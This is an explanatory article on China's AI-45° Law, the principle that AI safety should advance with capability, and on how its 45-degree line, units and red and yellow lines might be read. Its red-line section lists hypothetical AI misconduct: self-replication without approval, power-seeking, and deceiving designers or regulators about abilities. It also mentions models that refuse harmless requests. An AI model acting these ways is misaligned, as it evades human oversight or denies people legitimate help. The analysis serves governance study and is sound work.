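# The AI-45° Law: the principle that AI safety and capability should advance together

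## How the Shanghai AI Laboratory came to propose the AI-45° Law

The AI-45° Law is the principle that AI safety should improve in step with capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, development that follows the principle moves along a 45-degree line. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, and he and three colleagues set it out in an English-language position paper that December.

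"Law" here means a rule about how AI ought to develop, whereas Moore's law began as an observation about how many components engineers were fitting on a chip. By Zhou's own account, AI was not following his law when he named it, and the graph he showed his audience had capability far ahead of safety. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) present the law as a "guiding principle" in their position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*, and nobody has shown that AI systems naturally keep to the 45° line. The Chinese name, 人工智能45°平衡律, means roughly "the 45-degree law of balance for artificial intelligence". The English name omits "balance", although that word conveys the intent better than "law" does.

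Capability is what an AI system can do, and researchers usually measure it with tests of skills such as mathematics or programming. Safety is how reliably a system avoids harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match people across most intellectual work, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold. Alignment is the effort to make a system behave as its designers and users intend, and a safety evaluation is a test for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so English reports of the same remark may use either word.

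### The laboratory and its director

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute. Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it in July 2020 at an earlier World AI Conference, where companies and investors signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony (He Wei, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute". In Chinese science policy, a "new-type" institute is an independent body with a mix of investors and more freedom over hiring than a traditional state academy. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, which signed a cooperation agreement with the laboratory, calls it a national research unit. These descriptions suggest public backing, but they don't show who funds the laboratory or how much each funder contributes.

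The laboratory says it aims to produce original theory and key technologies, and to have a large effect on industry, healthcare and education. It trains its own large models, so it has a stake in both safety and capability, the two axes of Zhou's graph. Yang Chao, Lu Chaochao, Wang Yingchun and Zhou, who wrote the position paper, all belong to its Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Wang is also deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, and Zhou holds a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

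Zhou had run the laboratory for only three months when he gave the speech. His staff page, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, dates his appointment as director and chief scientist to 1 April 2024. Before that he spent fourteen years at IBM, rising from research scientist to director and chief scientist of the Watson group, and four years at the online retailer JD.com, where he was president of the cloud and AI business. In December 2021 he founded a start-up, Frontis.ai. He spent most of that career working on AI products and the research behind them, and his law reflects this by treating too much caution as a fault, as well as too little.

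On the day of the speech, Zhou also gave a talk on how to reach AGI at the conference's forum on frontier science. 郑 (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* ("Expert: fusing the general and the specialised is the strategic path to AGI"), reported his argument that the route has two dimensions, breadth (the ability to generalise across tasks) and professional depth. Early game-playing systems had depth without breadth. Large language models have breadth, but depth has been hard and expensive to add to them. Zhou wanted models in the corner of the graph where both are high, with more professional skill than 90 percent of human specialists. The graph in his speech that day set a condition on this plan for more capability.

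### The speech of July 2024

The World AI Conference is both a trade fair and a diplomatic event. In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its title, Premier Li Qiang opened it, and the hosts issued a Shanghai Declaration on governing AI. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107 at the 2024 conference, compared with 10 out of 133 in 2023. It lists Zhou's speech among the notable speeches.

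Zhou spoke in the plenary session on 4 July. The fullest account is 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024), *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy"), a report in the Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai daily. Zhou began with the public's worries, starting with data leaks, privacy and copyright, then malicious use such as forgery and disinformation, then bias and discrimination, and then the effect on jobs. He also mentioned loss of human control, referring to science-fiction films. He said most of these dangers were still potential, though early signs had appeared. He also cited the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures called for AI risk to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

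He attributed this worry to AI developing out of balance. His graph showed capability growing exponentially along the horizontal axis and, on the safety axis, a scatter of separate techniques, most of which developers apply late. He argued that the field needed a body of technique that puts safety first and still lets performance grow over the long run, and he called this way of thinking the "AI-45° balance law". He allowed short-term departures on either side of the line, but not long ones. He said developers would need strong technology, attention to safety at every stage of development, the participation of many parties, and governance able to adjust quickly to follow the law.

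He then offered a technical route, which he presented as one of several possible. The laboratory calls it the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, in homage to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on cause and effect. The bottom rung, approximate alignment, consists mainly of today's methods for training models on human preferences. On the second, "intervenable", researchers intervene in a system to find out what causes its behaviour. On the third, "reflectable", the system examines the effects and risks of its own actions while it pursues a task. Zhou placed current technology mostly on the first rung, with some attempts at the second, which would mean that the balance he was asking for depended on techniques that hardly existed yet.

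The next day he spoke on the subject again, more urgently and to a more specialised audience, at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted within the conference. According to Concordia AI's (2024) summary of his closing remarks, he warned that risks would grow as the technology approached "SuperAI", and he named loss of control among them, this time without referring to films. He called for countries to share safety technology and for a better balance of investment between capability and safety. At the same forum, Wang Yingchun described the law as progress on safety and capability at a ratio of about one to one.

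### "Crippled AI"

The position paper uses the term "crippled AI" for the condition that the law is meant to correct. In his speech, Zhou used the Chinese word 跛脚 ("lame" or "limping"), which more clearly suggests a body with one leg shorter than the other. The diagnosis is that safety work is reactive and fragmented, and that it lags behind capability.

Zhou's examples were red teaming, safety labels, guardrails and evaluation. In red teaming, testers attack a model to find inputs that make it fail. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students at the laboratory doing this with trick questions, such as one about the geography of the nonexistent Azkaban Desert in central Africa. A reliable model would point out that there is no such desert, but the article reports that the models failed to notice false premises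 of this kind. Safety labels, such as watermarks, mark text or images as machine-made. Guardrails are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. All these measures mostly take effect once a capable model exists, and each deals with its own class of problem. None makes the model itself less inclined to do harm, and Zhou wanted safety to be part of the design from the start.

This was a fair description of 2024, if a little sweeping. Developers were already using alignment methods during training, and Zhou acknowledged this by putting those methods on the bottom rung of his ladder. Other specialists shared his low opinion of the available tools. At the Concordia AI forum, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, stressed that adversarial attacks easily defeat existing safety methods, and the researchers on her panel agreed that current alignment techniques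 could not ensure that a model was safe. Participants in a second panel, on testing, found existing evaluations insufficient and ad hoc. Two of them wanted international cooperation on testing, and one, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for a shared definition of terms such as "red-teaming".

It is harder to show that safety lags behind capability than that safety work is fragmented. According to 郜 and colleagues, Zhou supported the claim by arguing that capability research was more systematic and had a denser concentration of talent, stronger commercial motives and far more computing power. These are inputs, whereas his graph is about results. A field could make good progress on safety with little effort if the problems turned out to be easy, or make none despite great effort. Safety research was also growing. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month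 on frontier safety from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, and the number of active research groups rose from 11 to 24 between May and December of that year. Zhou's claim is compatible with these figures if capability grew faster still, but showing that would require a common measure for the two axes, which he did not offer.

### The 1 percent figure

According to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), published on 11 July, Zhou said that "only 1 percent of investment" went to AI security or to work that puts safety first. The newspaper gives no source for the figure and does not identify the talk in which he used it. He may well have said it in the plenary speech, since the surrounding sentences make much the same comparison of talent, commercial motive and computing power. However, 郜 and colleagues report that comparison without any percentage.

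The figure would be hard to interpret even if it had a source. "Investment" could mean money, staff or computing power, in China or worldwide. The share also depends on what counts as safety. Training a chatbot on human preferences makes it both less harmful and more pleasant to use, so its cost could count as either safety or capability spending. Such choices could easily make the share several times higher. The 1 percent is best read as a rough expression of Zhou's view that safety receives very little.

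That view was common at the conference. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed at the Concordia AI forum that developers devote 10 percent of their research and development to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported devoting a third. If Zhou's figure were right, the first proposal would raise the share tenfold and the second more than thirtyfold. The law does not specify a share, and none follows from it, because equal progress in safety and capability might cost very different amounts.

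### From the speech to a research programme

Yang and colleagues turned the speech into a research agenda. They argue that the field had many proposals for assuring safety and many warnings about extreme risks, but no comprehensive guidance for balancing safety with capability. They present the law as that guidance and the causal ladder as the practical framework for following it. By August 2025 Xinhua Silk Road, a service of the state news agency, was describing the law as moving from concept to application. It reported that nearly a hundred large models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform and that more than 200 companies in Shanghai had received its safety training. These figures show how active the laboratory was, but the article gives no measurements of whether the models became safer as they became more capable.

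The main dates are these:

- 4 July 2024: Zhou presents the law in the plenary session of the World AI Conference.
- September 2024: he reports on the laboratory's safety work in Venice, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists.
- December 2024: Yang and colleagues publish the position paper.
- April 2025: Lu Chaochao presents the approach at a conference on AI in Singapore.
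- July 2025: the laboratory publishes a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with red and yellow lines, and SafeWork-R1, a model that it trained to improve in safety and capability together.
- February 2026: the laboratory issues an updated report on frontier risks.

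## What the law requires and how its line can be read

The laboratory has worded the law in two ways, and a developer could satisfy one while breaking the other. Yang and colleagues say that capability and safety should improve at the same rate, which would trace a 45° line on their graph of the two, the capability-safety plane. They allow some deviation from this line.

Zhou's speech defined the law by AI's position relative to the 45-degree line. As 郜 and colleagues report it, Zhou said that AI should develop broadly along the line, with short-term fluctuations, but should not stay below or above it for long. Xinhua Silk Road used nearly the same words in English a year later. *Physical AI* (2026), the laboratory's monograph on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, likewise states that neither capability nor safety should persistently outpace the other.

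Suppose a developer starts with safety far behind capability, then adds a point of safety for every point of capability. The two improve at the same rate, as Yang and colleagues ask. But the developer never reaches the 45° line, and Zhou's wording rules out staying below it for long. To meet Zhou's condition, the developer would have to improve safety faster than capability until safety caught up.

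The reports of the speech also leave open how long the "short term" may last, which could matter a good deal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how regulators might pace AI, uses a time scale from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that at full speed AI would need 18 months to go from automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that estimate, a one-year lapse, short by the standards of most industries, would cover two thirds of the period.

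### The upper limit on safety

Zhou's wording sets a ceiling on safety as well as a floor. The newspaper report and Xinhua's English version give the same reason for both limits, which is that staying on either side for long would hinder development and industrial use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, describing its AI45 platform for safety tools, applies that reason only to the ceiling. It says that the balance is below 45° "at present" and should not exceed it, "to avoid constraining development". *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Zhou co-wrote, gives a separate reason for each limit. It says that persistent dips below the line increase the risk of catastrophic misalignment, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

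The harms on the two sides of the line are very unequal. A stalled industry can usually catch up later, but Sun and colleagues write that a single catastrophic failure of advanced AI could be irreversible. Anyone who believes that should be much more willing to accept a long stay above the line than below it. Zhou's call for techniques that put safety first also favors staying above the line, although his wording doesn't distinguish between the two departures.

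The ceiling is also odd if the vertical axis measures safety. A spelling checker can do very little and harms almost nobody, so it sits well above the line, but nobody would want to make it more dangerous to bring it back. Zhou and his colleagues presumably object to the way safety measures divert computing power from capability, delay releases and make models refuse harmless requests. The ceiling makes sense as a limit on these effects. But then the vertical axis measures caution, and more caution does not always make a system safer.

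Because the laboratory places AI below the line, the ceiling constrains nobody for now. A developer could still cite the ceiling against a regulator who demanded proof of safety before any further gain in capability, because that demand might well keep AI above the line for years.

### Four readings of the line

Even someone who sets the ceiling aside has to decide what the line makes equal. It could be spending, gains, percentage growth or levels.

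Equal spending would mean that developers put as much money, staff or computing power into safety as into capability. Zhou invited this reading when he blamed the imbalance on a gap in investment. But the proposals made at the Shanghai conference that week were for less than equal spending. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed putting 10 percent of research and development into safety, and Ji Weidong favoured a third.

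Gan describes an example from the AI Futures Project that favors safety research well beyond parity with capability research. A developer reserves at least 70 percent of its computing power for serving customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's scenario of unregulated development, by contrast, the developer gives half its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety.

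Spending is probably the easiest of these quantities to audit, though the auditor still has to decide which computing jobs count as safety research. But it is a poor guide to results. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. He measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control. In his scenario, the final model's hazard without protection would be about 57 times the permitted maximum, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. That takes 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety and the research is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, longer than the 30 months his scenario allows for all of development.

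Gan fitted these figures to the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measuring them, but the logic does not depend on them. A rule that fixes shares of spending sets the pace of development and lets the risk vary, while a rule that caps the risk lets the delay vary. If the law is about spending, it is the first kind of rule.

The other three readings concern results and can be distinguished with simple algebra. Let C be a capability score, S a safety score, and Δ the change in a score over some period.

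- Equal gains: ΔS = ΔC. Each extra point of capability comes with an extra point of safety.
- Equal percentage growth: ΔS/S = ΔC/C. If capability grows by half, safety grows by half.
- Equal levels: S = C. The safety score matches the capability score.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they are. A model scores 100 for capability and 20 for safety, so the gap is 80 points. Its developer then trains a successor that scores 150 for capability. The law's demand on the successor's safety depends entirely on the reading:

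| Reading | Safety score required | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | Unknown; it depends on what the research yields | Unknown |
| Equal gains | 70 | 80 |
| Equal percentage growth | 30 | 120 |
| Equal levels | 150 | 0 |

If safety and capability gain the same number of points, the gap between them stays the same. If both rise by 50 percent, the gap also widens by 50 percent, because the same percentage adds fewer points to the lower safety score. Bringing them to equal levels closes the gap, but safety must then rise by 650 percent while capability rises by 50. A developer that raised its safety score from 20 to 40 could report that safety had doubled, growing at twice the percentage rate of capability. A critic could answer that the gap had widened from 80 points to 110. Both figures would be correct, and both sides could appeal to the law.

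The results diverge further if capability keeps growing exponentially. Two doublings take capability from 100 to 400. Under equal gains, safety rises from 20 to 320, or from a fifth of capability to four fifths. Under equal percentage growth, safety rises only to 80, which is still a fifth of capability, and the gap between the two grows from 80 points to 320.

The laboratory's publications do not make clear which reading is correct. "The same rate" could mean equal absolute gains or equal percentage growth. A 45-degree slope on ordinary axes means equal gains, but Zhou described capability as growing exponentially, and people usually measure exponential growth in percentages. His ban on staying below or above the line for long better fits a reading that requires equal levels of safety and capability, because those levels determine where a system is relative to the line.

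A chart in the paper by Sun and colleagues also supports reading the line as a comparison of levels of capability and safety. Using data from the website aiben.ch, they plot the capability scores of leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, against their safety scores. They treat the higher capability scores as evidence of imbalance, which is valid only if a given number of points means the same on both scales.

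*SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's report on the model it trained to follow the law, uses a much looser standard than any of the four readings in the table. It claims to achieve the law through the "coevolving" of safety and capability, which requires only that both improve. In the invented example, a successor with a safety score of 21 would pass, though a model that became more capable but less safe would still fail.

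### The problem of units

The calculations above assumed that safety and capability can be measured in meaningful points, but Yang and colleagues draw their diagram without a scale on either axis. This matters because the angle of a line on a graph depends on how the axes are scaled. Forty-five degrees has a definite meaning on a map, where both axes measure distance, but it has none on a graph of safety against capability until someone decides how much safety should occupy the same length as a given amount of capability.

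Suppose the testers in the example start to mark safety out of 1,000 instead of 100. The model's score of 20 becomes 200, which moves it from far below the line to far above it, though the model itself hasn't changed. Under the equal-levels reading, the model would now count as too safe. The equal-gains reading would require its successor to reach 250, or 25 on the old scale, where it previously required 70. Only the percentage-growth reading sets the same requirement on both scales, since 300 on the new scale equals 30 on the old one.

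Percentage growth has a different weakness, since it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the testers add 80 points to every safety score, perhaps because they decide that the worst model imaginable deserves an 80. The model's safety score rises from 20 to 100. Growth of 50 percent now requires its successor to score 150, which is 70 on the old scale. Before the change, the same rule required only 30. The equal-gains rule still requires the equivalent of 70 on the old scale, while the requirement under the equal-levels rule changes again.

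Using logarithmic axes also changes which kind of progress runs at 45 degrees. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If both axes are logarithmic, equal percentage growth traces a line at exactly 45 degrees. On ordinary axes, 50% growth in both measures, from (100, 20) to (150, 30), climbs at only about 11 degrees. A gain of 50 in both, from (100, 20) to (150, 70), climbs at 45 degrees on ordinary axes but at about 72 degrees on logarithmic ones. Researchers often use logarithmic axes for things that grow exponentially, so a designer could reasonably draw the graph either way, and the choice would decide which developers appeared to obey the law.

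In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Stevens distinguished several kinds of measurement scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as finishing places do in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Reading the 45° line as equal gains in safety and capability requires an interval scale for each, and reading it as equal percentage growth requires ratio scales. Reading it as equal levels requires a common scale for both.

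*CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots in healthcare, faces this problem in a narrower setting. It rejects the method of subtracting the capability a task requires from the capability a robot has demonstrated and approving the robot if the result is positive. Its scores come from graded rubrics, which only rank performance, so subtracting one from another is "not strictly meaningful". Computing the gap between an AI system's safety and its capability involves the same kind of subtraction, and those two scores also measure different things.

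The laboratory's closest thing to a safety scale is also a ranking. Sun and colleagues extend the causal ladder from three rungs to five levels by splitting the reflection rung into three. At the mimetic level, a system anticipates risks by imitating behaviour already known to be safe. At the evolutionary level, its safeguards adapt, and at the verifiable level, it can prove its safety guarantees.

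A line drawn with these levels on the vertical axis would have no particular slope, because there is no basis for assuming that the step from the first level to the second is as large as the step from the fourth to the fifth.

Gan's model shows what a meaningful scale might look like. He measures safety knowledge by the protection it provides, so each unit can stand for one halving of the hazard. His capability index runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it dominates top experts. To keep the final model at the permitted hazard, safety knowledge must increase by about 5.8 units as capability goes from 0 to 1. On a graph with equal units, a straight line between those end points would climb at about 80 degrees. Dividing the same capability range into 5.8 units would bring the slope to 45 degrees without changing the hazard. In a model like this, the risk calculation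 determines the required slope, and there is no particular reason for it to be 45 degrees.

### Whether safety is one quantity

Better units would not help if safety were not a single quantity. Yang and colleagues generally treat trustworthiness as a broad form of safety, so the vertical axis covers many properties. The dangers in Zhou's speech ranged from data leaks to loss of human control. A model may handle private data very well and still help people write malware. To give it one safety score, someone must decide how much its good handling of private data offsets its help with malware.

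*CRAB-H* argues that for some harms, a surplus on one dimension should never offset a deficit on another, as it can when scores are subtracted or averaged. Its example is a robot that moves patients between beds. Nobody should certify the robot for that job if it cannot detect falls, however well it navigates. The same reasoning supports judging a model by its worst score on any serious hazard instead of its average safety score. This would make the law stricter and prevent a developer from staying on the line by improving whatever was easiest.

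A score also covers only the harms that its designers thought of and could test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines AIR 2024, a benchmark built around the risks named in regulations and other institutional rules. AIR 2024 tests each model alone, with single exchanges, so it misses dangers that develop over a long conversation or when several models and users interact. It also records few of its blind spots beyond those of its regulatory sources. A model could score steadily higher on such a test, and so appear to follow the 45° line, while the untested dangers grew.

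Safety is also hard to define without reference to capability. *CRAB-H* scores fall detection as a skill, but it also helps keep patients from harm. A chatbot needs some knowledge of chemistry to recognise that a request concerns a nerve agent. Incapacity can also look like safety, because a model that cannot write working code will score well on a test of whether it writes working malware. Safety tests therefore probably measure partly skill or the lack of it, and safety and capability scores may move together for that reason alone.

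Gan's model separates safety knowledge from hazard. Safety knowledge accumulates through research and can grow while capability stands still, whereas hazard depends on both knowledge and capability. The law's vertical axis could show either one. If it shows knowledge, a developer can follow the line exactly and still run a growing risk, because capability may add danger faster than knowledge removes it. If it shows how low the hazard is, a model that is only as safe as its predecessor traces a horizontal line, so the law requires each more capable model to be less dangerous than the last. That is a far more ambitious requirement, and it is not obvious that Zhou intended it.

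### Hard cases

If the law requires equal levels of safety and capability, a weak, unsafe model can satisfy it and still hurt people. A model with invented scores of 10 for both would be exactly on the line. According to Xinhua Silk Road, students at the laboratory test models with trick questions, such as whether a woman in the third month of pregnancy can take cetirizine, an allergy drug. The harm from a confident wrong answer depends on whether she believes it, and she may believe a poor model as readily as a good one. Such cases call for a minimum level of safety at every level of capability, which a line starting at zero does not provide.

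A very capable model with an excellent safety score poses a harder problem. Suppose it answers a million requests a day and behaves safely in 99.999 percent of them, which leaves ten failures a day. The model is still very safe if these are all rude replies, but not if even one a year gives working help to someone making a pathogen. The score is the same in both cases. A test might also miss the failures, because a sample of 1,000 randomly chosen requests would contain none about 99 times in 100.

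Counting incidents after release does not remove the difficulty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses the records that makers of self-driving cars keep of crashes and "disengagements", when the automated system gives up control. Even if these counts are accurate, a drop in them does not show that a car is safer until someone has established how the events relate to safe driving under stated conditions. Similarly, when an AI developer reports fewer harmful outputs, users may have asked easier questions, or the remaining failures may be worse.

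Percentages also make progress against rare failures look small. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point, although it cuts failures from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Going from 50 to 75 percent adds 25 points and only halves failures. If progress under the law is measured in points, the second improvement gets nearly all the credit. On a scale like Gan's, it would count as one halving and the improvement to 99.9 percent as more than three. Neither scale accounts for the severity of each failure, so the developer would still need to weigh a death differently from an insult.

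The potential for harm can also grow while a model's capability and safety scores stay the same. If a company connects a model to its customers' email, then to their bank accounts, and later to laboratory equipment, the model's answers on tests of skill and safety don't change. Its point on the graph does not move, but its mistakes can now do far more harm. Sun and colleagues list "affordance", a system's ability to take actions with real impact, alongside intelligence and self-generated goals as one of three ingredients that make AI most dangerous when combined. Neither axis of the 45-degree graph shows affordance, unless capability includes everything a system has permission to do.

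The graph has no axis for time, although risk depends on it. Gan distinguishes the hazard of having a model in use, which accumulates each month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within a year and about 45 percent within five. A model used for five years is therefore much more dangerous over its lifetime than one retired after a year, even if both sit at the same point on the graph. A fast climb along the line and a slow one also look the same on the graph, which leaves open whether following the law would ever require a developer to slow down.

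### The law as a rule of thumb

A defender of the law can reply that nobody offered it as a formula. Zhou called it a system of technical thinking and said that development should follow the line "broadly". Yang and colleagues leave its validation to future work. On this view, the 45-degree line is a picture of balance and doesn't need units. The advice that fire precautions should keep pace with a building's height has no units either, but it is still good advice, and the people who write building codes turn it into requirements for sprinklers and staircases.

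This defence is fair, and it leaves the law with some content. Changing a scale's units, moving its zero or making it logarithmic does not change which of two scores is higher. So if capability rises over several generations of a model while safety stays flat or falls, that pattern will appear on any such scale, and it violates the law under every reading except equal spending. The law also rules out a plan to finish building AGI and make it safe afterwards. Its ceiling rules out holding capability still indefinitely while safety keeps improving.

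However, accepting this defence means giving up Zhou's original complaint that safety was improving more slowly than capability. If the law only requires both to rise, the field he criticised may already have been obeying it. If it requires them to rise equally, someone has to choose the tests and units and defend the choice. A developer could do this for itself by naming, before training begins, its tests, the worst result it would accept on each and the longest lapse it would allow. The law would then be testable for that developer, though a rival who chose different tests could reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

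Sun and colleagues propose a different solution that doesn't use the angle. A developer first verifies that a system lies within a defined safety margin, then designs every upgrade so that the new version also lies within it. If both conditions hold, all later versions are safe by induction. The second condition is the hard one to meet, because an upgrade may bring abilities that nobody foresaw when setting the margin. They accept that systems will inevitably meet risks beyond their safeguards. When that happens, they would have the developer halt the system, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version whose safety it can verify.

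A margin of this kind would deal with several of the hard cases. It can apply to weak and strong models alike, be stricter for a model with access to a bank account, and treat a pathogen differently from an insult. Someone has to specify in advance, for each serious danger, how close a system may come before its developer must act, but safety and capability don't need a common unit.

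## The red and yellow lines on the diagram

Yang and colleagues added two danger limits to their graph, which resemble the safety margin that Sun and colleagues wanted more than the 45° line does. A red line is a limit that a system must not cross because the outcome would be catastrophic or intolerable. A yellow line is an early-warning threshold at which a system needs stronger safeguards, before it reaches a red line. Zhou had already suggested both in his July 2024 speech, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the following year's conference.

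### What the diagram shows

The red and yellow lines both lie below the 45° line, in the "crippled AI" region. Yang and colleagues put the red area at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low, with the yellow line before it as a warning. A developer that keeps adding capability without improving safety moves right on the graph, away from the 45° line, past the yellow line and into the red area.

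The diagram's axes have no scale, so the edge of the red area could take several shapes. If the area begins where safety falls below a fifth of capability, it would include a toy model with invented scores of 5 for capability and 0.5 for safety, although such a model could hardly cause a catastrophe. The area might instead begin where capability exceeds safety by 80 points. It would then exclude the toy model but include one with 1,000 for capability and 900 for safety, even though those two scores are nearly equal. Yang and colleagues define red-line risks as those that could lead to irreversible and catastrophic outcomes, so they probably meant the area to start only at some minimum capability.

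The yellow line's stated purpose doesn't quite match its position on the diagram. The line is meant to signal when a system's capabilities approach a dangerous level. Models below the threshold would need only basic testing, and models above it would need more rigorous assurance. A threshold on capability alone would be a vertical line on this graph, crossing the 45° line, so a very capable model would pass it however safe it was. Yet the caption places the yellow line within the "crippled AI" region, where only models with lagging safety can reach it.

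The difference matters to a developer with a strong safety record, because enough safety work exempts a model from the extra scrutiny if the yellow line slopes, but not if it is vertical. A vertical line seems more sensible, because the scrutiny is needed to find out whether the model deserves its high safety score.

### The Beijing statement

Yang and colleagues took their red lines from a meeting of scientists and policy experts in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, four months before Zhou's speech. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), after one at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24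 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and British government officials.

The five items in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are, in paraphrase:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should not be able to copy itself, or make itself better, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
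- Power-seeking: a system should not act to gain undue power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: a system should not make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

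The items on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. The item on power-seeking forbids a behavior, and the one on weapons concerns what people can do with a system's help. Deception is on the list largely because tests for the other dangers are unreliable if a system can hide its abilities. None of the items compares a system's safety with its capability.

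The signatories wrote mainly for governments and wanted them to enforce the lines through domestic regulation and international collaboration. Yang and colleagues repeat their view that this would take both governance and technical safety methods. They also expect red lines to "increase" as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. That could mean more kinds of catastrophe or a greater chance of each, but the diagram allows for neither because its red area is fixed.

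### Forbidden outcomes and dangerous regions

Yang and colleagues write that the law lets them illustrate the Beijing red lines "more clearly", as a region to the lower right of the 45° line. But this changes what a red line is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on estimating AI risk, traces red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. These treaties treat some risks as categorically intolerable, so they ban the weapons rather than require careful management. A state may not keep nerve gas, for example, however well it guards it. On the 45° graph, however, a developer can leave the red area by adding safety, so any capability is permissible if there is enough safety to match.

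The ability to self-replicate makes a good test. Take three invented models, all able to copy themselves to other machines without permission:

| Invented model | Has the forbidden outcome occurred? | Has it crossed the Beijing line on ability? | Is it in the red area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 90, safety 90; has never copied itself | No | Yes | No |
| Capability 90, safety 10; has never copied itself | No | Yes | Yes |
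| Capability 90, safety 90; has copied itself once | Yes | Yes | No |

The Beijing signatories would object to all three models. The graph flags only the model with the poor safety score, and shows the one that has actually escaped as acceptable. Testers would presumably lower that model's score once they heard about the escape, but that would be too late to prevent the failure, which is what the graph was supposed to do.

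Yang and colleagues could reasonably reply that the red area shows where the forbidden outcomes are likely, much as a flood map shows where water is likely to reach. A capable model with weak safeguards is more likely to copy itself than one with strong safeguards, and the graph does put the first nearer to danger. But each danger would then need its own map. Stopping a model from helping with a nerve agent may take quite different safeguards from stopping it from copying itself, so there is no reason for the edge of the red area to fall in the same place for both.

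The wider debate has not settled what a red line should limit. According to Concordia AI, its chief executive, Brian Tse, called red lines "risks that may be intolerable to the international community" at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he proposes red lines around unacceptable outcomes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a campaign the organisation helped to launch for enforceable limits on AI applications, capabilities and behaviours. A government could already ban an application by law, but a ban on a capability is harder to apply because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

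### The framework of July 2025

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which made the red and yellow lines easier to use. Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, covering risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. The lab's technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to 18 models.

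In the report, red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. A developer looks for these scenarios by examining the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. The environment is the setting in which the model runs, including what the model can access. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause harm, and the enabling capability is the skill that makes the harm possible. A threat requires a particular combination of the three.

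The laboratory's web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from the model's own propensity to undermine human control, accidents from operators' errors or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it. The technical report examines seven risks from three of these domains. It leaves out accidents, so it doesn't assign any model a zone for the harm it might do by mistake, for example in a power station.

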